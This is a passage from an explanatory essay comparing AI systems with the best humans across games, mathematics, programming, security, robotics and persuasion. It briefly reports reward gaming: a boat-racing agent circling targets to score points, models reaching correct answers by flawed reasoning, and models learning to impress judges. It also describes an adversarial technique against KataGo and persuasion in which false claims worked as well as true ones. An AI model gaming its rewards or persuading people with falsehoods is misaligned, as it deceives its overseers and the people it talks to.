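A model may also score higher without doing the intended task. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled through the same few targets and scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race. Mathematics has a milder form of the problem, because checkers usually test only the final answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a model late in training answered most of its easier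 practice questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

### Does this training add ability or bring it out?

Training of this kind greatly raises test scores, but researchers disagree about what it teaches. The base model may already have been able to solve the same problems occasionally, in which case the training only makes it succeed more often. The model would then still be limited by what it learned from human text.

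To find out, researchers compare pass@k before and after training, averaged over many problems. In an invented example with two problems, training can raise one figure and lower the other:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, one base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training adds no fundamentally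 new reasoning. But a small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did learn to solve problems its base model couldn't.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They used AIME, an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to about 64% of problems within 1,024 attempts. When they counted only attempts with both sound reasoning and the right answer, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But they relied on another language model to judge the reasoning, and luck can't explain every correct answer. Yue and colleagues had checked solutions by hand, looking at the six hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved and they could judge. They found sound reasoning for five of them, though six problems are too few to settle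 the matter.

Research in 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@256 falls largely because developers keep training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably almost 100% already, so more training on it can't raise that figure but does make the model's solutions less varied. In the paper's experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times did become solvable, but a larger number were no longer solved, so the total fell despite these gains.

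Cai and colleagues increased the total number of problems that models could solve. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a teacher's worked solutions, and then let it practise. Across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher probably supplied the missing ideas, so this is weak evidence that a model could have found them alone.

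Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If it sometimes solves the whole problem, training makes it more reliable. If it has mastered only the parts, training may teach it to combine them. In a 2025 experiment that Qu cites, Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, but never showed them f(g(x)), and the models learned the combination through reinforcement learning. In Qu's own tests on three small models, however, mastering every part did not help when the model never happened to produce a complete solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that, in programming, success on new combinations of familiar skills rose from almost nothing to 60–70%, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of idea.

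Making old skills reliable can look like a new ability. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete all ten once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it will succeed 35% of the time. Researchers could fairly describe this either as only sharpening ten existing skills or as enabling the model to do something it could never do in practice.

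A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved". Most of the experiments use models far smaller than the leading companies' systems, and those companies publish little about their training. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens and combines abilities a model already has. This limits a model's originality but does not keep it at the human level, since no person knows everything a large model has read about.

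### The prediction about checkable work

Search, self-play and reinforcement learning all need a score that is easy to obtain and hard to cheat, while averaging seems to stop helping when the teachers make the same mistakes. If these are the main ways to exceed human ability, machines should surpass the best people first at tasks with checkable results, such as games, formal proofs and programs with tests. They should do so later, if at all, at tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one.

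Besides a good checker, a machine needs to be able to make attempts quickly and without causing much damage. This is a problem for robots, because a fall is easy to detect but takes time and may break something. Some attempts must also succeed. A computer could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, but a model that never comes close to a proof would learn nothing from its failures. Some nontechnical tasks are easier to check than technical ones. A charity can easily count how much money a fundraiser brings in, while experts might argue for decades about a new theory in physics.

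The prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because people can recognise superhuman work only where they can judge it. If a program wrote the best essay ever written on ethics, critics would probably disagree about whether it was the best.

It is uncertain how far skill carries over to work that can't be checked. The best reason to expect it to is that some of what models practise is useful everywhere. Qu cites Gandhi and colleagues on four habits that help models improve through reinforcement learning: checking results, backing out of dead ends, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. A lawyer preparing a case needs all four. Qu also cites Chu and colleagues, who found that what models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to new cases, in settings where models trained on worked examples tended to memorise.

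The direct evidence is less encouraging. Wen and colleagues studied a model that had practised on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It did not improve on Minerva, which has many physics questions and freer-form answers. In *OMEGA* (2025), practice improved performance on familiar kinds of mathematics problem, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. Both tests are still much closer to the training than running a ministry or raising a child would be. Both studies also used small models and short training, so they can't rule out that larger models transfer more of what they learn to new tasks.

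Developers are therefore looking for substitutes for a checker. *DARL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning makes it more confident in a reference answer, which avoids the need for a program that can mark free-form work. Somebody still has to supply the reference answer, so the method works best for questions that people can already answer. Developers can also reward whatever human judges or other models prefer. This can improve the work as long as the judges can tell good work from bad. When they can't, the model learns to impress them, and it could become superhuman at that without its work improving.

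## Have machines passed the best humans at work that can be checked?

Machines have passed the best humans in several fields where work can be checked. Programs beat every human player at chess and Go under normal conditions, predict the shapes of proteins more accurately than any research team had managed without them, and outscore the best student teams in programming contests. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems also produced computer-checked proofs on mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. AI systems do much worse at long software projects, although a computer can check those too, and robots handle objects far more slowly than people do.

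The comparisons vary a lot in quality. Deep Blue played the world champion under tournament rules, but several of the most quoted results of 2026 include no human score.

### Games

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. That 58% score corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo points, which is too small to establish in six games. Kasparov had also won their match the year before. The main evidence that machines play chess better than any human comes from later programs, which are roughly 700 Elo points ahead of the best human.

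Go took almost twenty years longer. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one in 2016. A newer version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, three games to none in 2017. Lee won his one game after playing a move that AlphaGo had rated extremely unlikely, and the program then played badly for several moves.

More training made such lapses rarer but didn't eliminate them. An opponent that Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained against the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo was searching deeply enough to play at superhuman strength. The opponent let KataGo surround a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounded the ring KataGo had built. KataGo didn't detect the danger to the ring in time, though a competent amateur would have. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers,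 learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

In 2024 Pelrine, Gleave and others tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions of this kind to its training, and that version resisted the original attack but lost 91% of its games to a newly trained attacker. A version trained against a series of new attackers lost 81% of its games to the next one. A program built on a different type of neural network lost 78%.

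A program can be superhuman at Go on average but play worse than an amateur in the worst case. Similarly, image classifiers can beat people on ordinary photographs but fail on slightly altered ones.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested how well researchers can predict it. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answer.

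In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold was compared with about a hundred research groups, which could use their own software and any expert judgement they liked. This is one of the strongest results in any field because AlphaFold beat well-equipped teams, not just individuals, on questions with hidden answers.

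AlphaFold only predicts protein structures, and it is less reliable for the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. It gives a confidence score with each prediction, so biologists can see where they still need a measurement.

### Set problems in mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the one that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models from each other.

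The closest thing to a human baseline is a contest Epoch held in 2025 on easier FrontierMath problems. About 40 subject experts and strong undergraduates worked in eight teams for four and a half hours, with internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. GPT-6 Astra is therefore almost certainly better than any individual at answering such questions across all of mathematics. But a specialist with several weeks and a problem from her own field would do far better than these teams did, and FrontierMath can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is better than the relevant specialist at each problem, since a person wrote and solved every one.

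A proof is harder to grade than a final answer. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tested AI on ten research problems that people had recently solved but not yet published. Anonymous experts in each field graded the attempts. Husain (2026) reports in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that, in the results of 10 June, none of the four systems matched the standard of a top mathematician. Some cited incorrect facts or references, although they had been instructed to check.

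The entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from academic groups at UCLA, Princeton and ETH Zurich. Google's Aletheia, which is designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos did not take part, because the organisers could not verify that nobody had helped the systems. The test also favours people by design, because it includes only problems that a mathematician has already solved. The human score is therefore 100%, however the mathematicians would have done on problems they hadn't chosen. This makes the test a good way to find out whether AI can replace the person who solved a problem, but a poor way to find out whether AI is better at research problems in general.

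Husain adds that solving an old puzzle is very different from solving a new research problem. She was writing about a problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which had been open for 80 years when an OpenAI model solved it that May. The next results were on much more famous problems.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included a question about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call "blowing up". A real fluid can't do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations stop describing real fluids at that point.

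OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that blow-up can happen. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that narrows and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

Clay accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Statements C and D are that the motion can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which answered the question as Clay posed it but left open whether the motion can break down with no outside force. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve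 their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released, so this stronger claim still needs checking.

OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents in the successful group had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years. They wrote roughly 130 billion word fragments on the problem, as much text as a million books. The fair comparison is therefore with the field, which had worked on the question for about 90 years, and OpenAI's system beat it on this problem. Researchers helped by passing on insights and by telling the agents that another group had just solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity.

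GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step against basic axioms. A Lean check doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code still contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

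The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argues that OpenAI's statement that it will not claim the prize suggests doubt, since a company that had clearly solved the problem would claim it. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI could not have collected the money in September. Clay considers a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it.

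The dispute over earlier work is more serious. OpenAI started its work after hearing a rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster. The pair had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to prove blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof were spreading among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it, and it accepts that they were first to solve their version of the Euler problem. But it also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

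According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. It also bears on how original the machine's work was, since people would deserve part of the credit for the approach if traces of the pair's ideas had reached the model. OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result covers a fluid with no outside force, while the pair's uses one. Outsiders can compare the published proofs, but they can't inspect the training data.

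### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the number of significant results at 706 and says mathematicians call the release "The Drop". Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so the total counts claims, some much better supported than others.

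OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One was a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. People had proved it for up to three dimensions. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the AI's output for both so that experts could begin to study it.

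The last concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem requires a solver to show that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model addressed only the first requirement. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied that the Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee published the code, which is about a million lines long, but not the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which its members said they did not claim to fully understand.

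The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone". He said it builds on a programme Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On that view, the AI did a great deal of skilled work on an approach a person had already found. This is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to his quality superintelligence. Witten knows of no similar start on the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

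### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the most famous open problem in mathematics in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is off by less than (√x · ln x) / (8π) for all but small x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be within about 1.1 million of that.

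On 20 November, the day of the Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which no person could check by reading, so mathematicians checked it with software. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies the result on four grounds, each ruling out a different fault.

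| Possible fault | What the communities did about it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the real Riemann hypothesis | Used the statement already in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, which experts had vetted |
| The code has gaps or doesn't run | Had dozens of people compile it, all without errors |
| The code proves some other, easier statement | Compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement, using two independent tools |
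| A bug in Lean lets a false step through | Ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages |

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis 20 months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a separate check. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile, that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that these theorems include a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

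Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using one program to check another's work isn't circular, because a language model is statistical and prone to error, while a proof checker is an older, strictly literal kind of program. A false proof would also have to exploit a bug in every checker. The proof is now about as secure as a result can be when nobody understands it in full, though Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether its rules, which predate modern AI, allow it to award Alpöge the prize.

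It is less clear who should count as the solver. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though its attempt led to a new partial result. In November, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he had not mastered. He wrote in his announcement that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The result is therefore good evidence that a mathematician with Claude can beat all mathematicians without it, but weaker evidence about what Claude can do alone.

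Even that comparison depends on whether a rival proof is correct. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI and shared it with colleagues months before. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a person proved the hypothesis at about the same time, and Claude's advantage was finishing a checkable version sooner. If it has a serious gap, people had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and it was solved within months of AI becoming good at research mathematics.

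### Better than which mathematicians?

Few people expected this pace. Understanding AI notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Solving, within months, a string of problems that whole fields had failed to solve would count as evidence of superintelligence in mathematics, and the record since May is close to that. It does not show that AI is better than the best mathematicians at every part of their work. We mostly hear about the successes. In September OpenAI set its agents to work on all six open Millennium problems, and they solved one. Nobody can tell how they would have done on the others, because OpenAI moved agents off them once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

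Unlike a Go program, which has to play every game well, a system that searches for proofs needs to succeed only once, because the proof checker Lean rejects failed attempts. An unreliable system can therefore be superhuman at mathematics if someone pays for enough attempts.

No one knows yet whether the proofs contain new ideas. Tao had said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. According to Understanding AI, Alpöge's proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains either.

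### Programming

In the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students had five hours and one computer to solve twelve problems. The best of the 139 teams solved eleven. OpenAI's system solved all twelve under the same time limit, eleven of them on the first attempt and the hardest on the ninth. Google's system solved ten. The human contestants were the world's best students, not the best programmers of any age, and the AI systems were not limited to one computer. Two months earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had beaten OpenAI's program in a ten-hour contest on problems that have no perfect solution, only better and worse ones.

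Contest problems are short and artificial, but a test from late 2026 used scientific programs. Each system had up to 12 hours to improve a working program, and hidden test cases determined the score. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 beat an expert's solution on 86 of 100 tasks, compared with 81 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 67 for GLM-5.3 and 61 for Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 won by more than five points on 72 tasks.

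A system that beat the expert solution would not necessarily beat the best expert, because each task had only one reference solution and another specialist might have written a better one. Each system also tried each task only once, so the difference between 86 and 81 could easily be chance. All the tasks had outputs that a computer could score, and none needed a new experiment.

Long projects are much harder for the same models. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent must build on its own earlier code. Some of the 69 tasks begin with an empty workspace and require a complete system, such as an interpreter for the programming language PHP. The reference solution for the interpreter is about 37,000 lines long, which would take a programmer finishing 100 lines a day about a year and a half. Later steps change less code, but agents still spent a median of 45 minutes on each.

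| Model | All tasks | Making code faster | Adding features | Upgrading versions | Moving to a new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 34.7% | 12.5% | 8.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 45.8% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 12.5% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 17.3% |

GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, came last of these four. Opus 5.5 solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but 18.5% on an average attempt, so part of its problem is reliability. Neither figure compares the model with people. A single engineer would also fail many of these tasks in the time the agents took, but a good team on a normal schedule routinely builds such systems.

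Individual cases can differ greatly from these averages. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A translation is easier to check than most projects because the new program should do exactly what the old one does. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build AI systems, Opus 5.5 was level with the human baseline at one stage of the work, where each solved 18 tasks that the other did not.

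### Computer security

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the hacking ability of AI models on simulated networks called "ranges". Its best-known range imitates a company's network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

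The 20 hours are an estimate, not a measurement, so the result doesn't show whether the model is better than the best human attackers. An expert who needed 20 hours but always succeeded would be more reliable than a model that succeeds three times in ten, though that may not matter to an attacker who can try again. The range also had no defenders watching for intruders, as a well-run company would have.

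Finding unknown flaws in real software is a more demanding test, because no one has planted a flaw to be found. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that AI had found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it, and had drafted repairs. Linux is among the most closely inspected programs, so human experts had missed these flaws or not had time to look for them. The figure comes from the AI's developer, and it doesn't show whether AI found harder flaws than a person could or merely searched much more code.

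### Research projects, office software and robots

Most scientific work involves more than one proof or program. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 research projects in 11 fields, including mathematics, medicine and robotics. Each has a goal, a set of data and automatic scoring. In one, an AI agent receives snapshots of a changing two-dimensional pattern and has to work out a model of it, predict its later state and extract some physical quantities. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of AI model and software on the same projects, with different amounts of help.

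| What the agent receives | Average score out of 100 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, data and a full step-by-step method | 50.91 | 72.29 |
| Goal, data and the general method | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| Goal and data only | 26.62 | 51.60 |

Removing the detailed procedure lowered the average system's score by almost 22 points, and removing the general method as well lowered it by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems' main weakness is turning a method into a working procedure rather than choosing the method. Adding irrelevant information made almost no difference.

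*ASI-Bench* also concludes that current systems are still far from doing research on their own. But it has no human baseline, so nobody knows how a score of 51.60 compares with human performance. A team of specialists with several months would presumably come close to 100, since specialists produced the reference results. A single physicist given all 60 projects, most of them outside physics, would probably score much lower than the best system if limited to the hour or less that the agents typically took for each. The results date from August 2026 and don't include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

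Ordinary office work allows a clearer comparison, though not with experienced users. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, asks an agent to complete 369 tasks with everyday software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser's settings. Computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version. That puts the model level with students using unfamiliar programs, and probably below an office worker who uses them every day. The tasks are also short, and *Multi-step SWE* suggests that success rates fall steeply when each step depends on the last.

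Robots remain furthest behind. A person operating the same robot arm by remote control is a fairer baseline for a program than a person working by hand, because hands are much better equipment. PhAIL is a test in which a robot arm moves goods from one bin to another, as in a warehouse. In its spring 2026 results, the best program moved about 64 items an hour, a remote operator about 330, and a person working by hand more than 1,300. So the program was about five times slower than a person using the same arm, and the equipment accounted for another factor of four.

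This tests general-purpose control programs. Factory robots that repeat one fixed movement have been faster and more precise than people for decades, but only when every part is in its expected place.

### The results side by side

| Field | Best machine result | Comparison group and conditions | Better than the best humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 700 Elo points ahead | World champions; the two rating scales match only roughly | Yes |
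| Go | AlphaGo won 4–1 and 3–0 | Two of the world's best players, match rules | Yes on average, but not against opponents who know a program's weakness |
| Protein structures | Median error of 0.96 ångströms | About 100 research groups, using any method; next best 2.8 | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | No group of people has taken the whole test | Broader than any individual; unproven against specialists |
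| First Proof, June 2026 | Below expert standard | The mathematicians who had solved each problem, no time limit | No, for the four systems tested |
| Famous open problems | Navier–Stokes with an outside force; Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician | The whole field, over decades | Yes on Navier–Stokes, with some human guidance; for Riemann, a human–AI team |
| Programming contests | 12 of 12 problems | Best student team, 11 of 12 in five hours | Better than the best students |
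| Improving scientific programs | 86 wins in 100 tasks | One expert solution for each task | Better than most of the reference solutions |
| Long software projects | 18.5% of tasks | Automatic tests, no human score | Not shown |
| Attacking a simulated network | Complete in 3 of 10 attempts | Estimate of 20 hours for an expert, no active defenders | Not shown |
| Research projects (*ASI-Bench*) | 51.60 out of 100 | No human baseline | Not shown |
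| Office software (OSWorld) | 75% | Students new to the programs, 72% | Not shown |
| Moving goods with a robot arm | About 64 items an hour | A person operating the same arm, about 330 | No |

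## Have machines passed people at persuasion, forecasting and judgement?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could far outperform people at most important work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that machines beat people so heavily at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few other tasks need high-speed calculation. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor also count tools as part of human ability, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

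Narayanan and Kapoor think that "irreducible error", the part of the result that depends on chance, limits performance in many other fields. If an election turns on a scandal that nobody could foresee, even a perfect forecaster will get it wrong. They believe that trained people are already close to this limit in forecasting and persuasion, which would leave AI little room to do better. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They admit that these predictions are a little vague, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as a persuader's limited patience.

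### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated it again. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by giving information.

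| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of an online panel | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
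| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research in all | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are measured against the control group. AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate estimate, so the last row implies a slightly larger effect for AI than the other rows do.

The debaters chose the ten topics themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. Before the second experiment they spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average of 13.9 points, and the best reached 9.9. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

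The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they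 gave.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. This correlation between a few averages doesn't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, but it is consistent with the AI losing its lead under the restriction.

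The claims did not have to be true to persuade participants. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

The AI showed what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence at this task more than quality superintelligence, since word for word it was no more convincing than a coached champion. The setting also favoured the AI, because canvassers normally talk to people aloud and much real persuasion happens between people who know each other. The chat program also stopped everyone from pasting text and human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply.

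### Does this refute the argument about human limits?

In these conversations, AI changed opinions about one and a half times as much as elite debaters did, apparently because it was faster. The experiments are strong evidence against the general argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor thought that trained persuaders were near the limit and that speed was irrelevant in most fields.

Their actual prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Donating does cost money, but they had already rejected that kind of evidence. In their essay, they discuss an earlier experiment in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and they object that people often give to charity voluntarily. Someone who cares about children and learns what a small gift can pay for may be acting on her own values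 when she gives. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, but that is premature for persuasion against self-interest.

A direct test would be difficult to run. People worry about cases like a pensioner handing her savings to a fraudster, and no ethics committee would allow an experiment that closely imitated them. Researchers could use small losses instead, for example by asking the AI to talk participants into taking the lower of two payments. They would need human persuaders to attempt the same thing, because a high success rate for AI would not show that it does better than a skilled confidence trickster.

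The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. A canvasser who could paste in whatever an AI wrote would presumably persuade as well as the AI, but then the AI would be doing the persuading. If people may use any AI, no result could show that AI outperforms them. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by mentioning only "simple automated tools" in their prediction. A fair version of the experiment would give the canvassers a search engine and a library of prepared paragraphs, which might remove much of the AI's lead if that lead comes mostly from volume.

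### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting is easier to judge than persuasion because events eventually show who was right. The usual measure is the Brier score:

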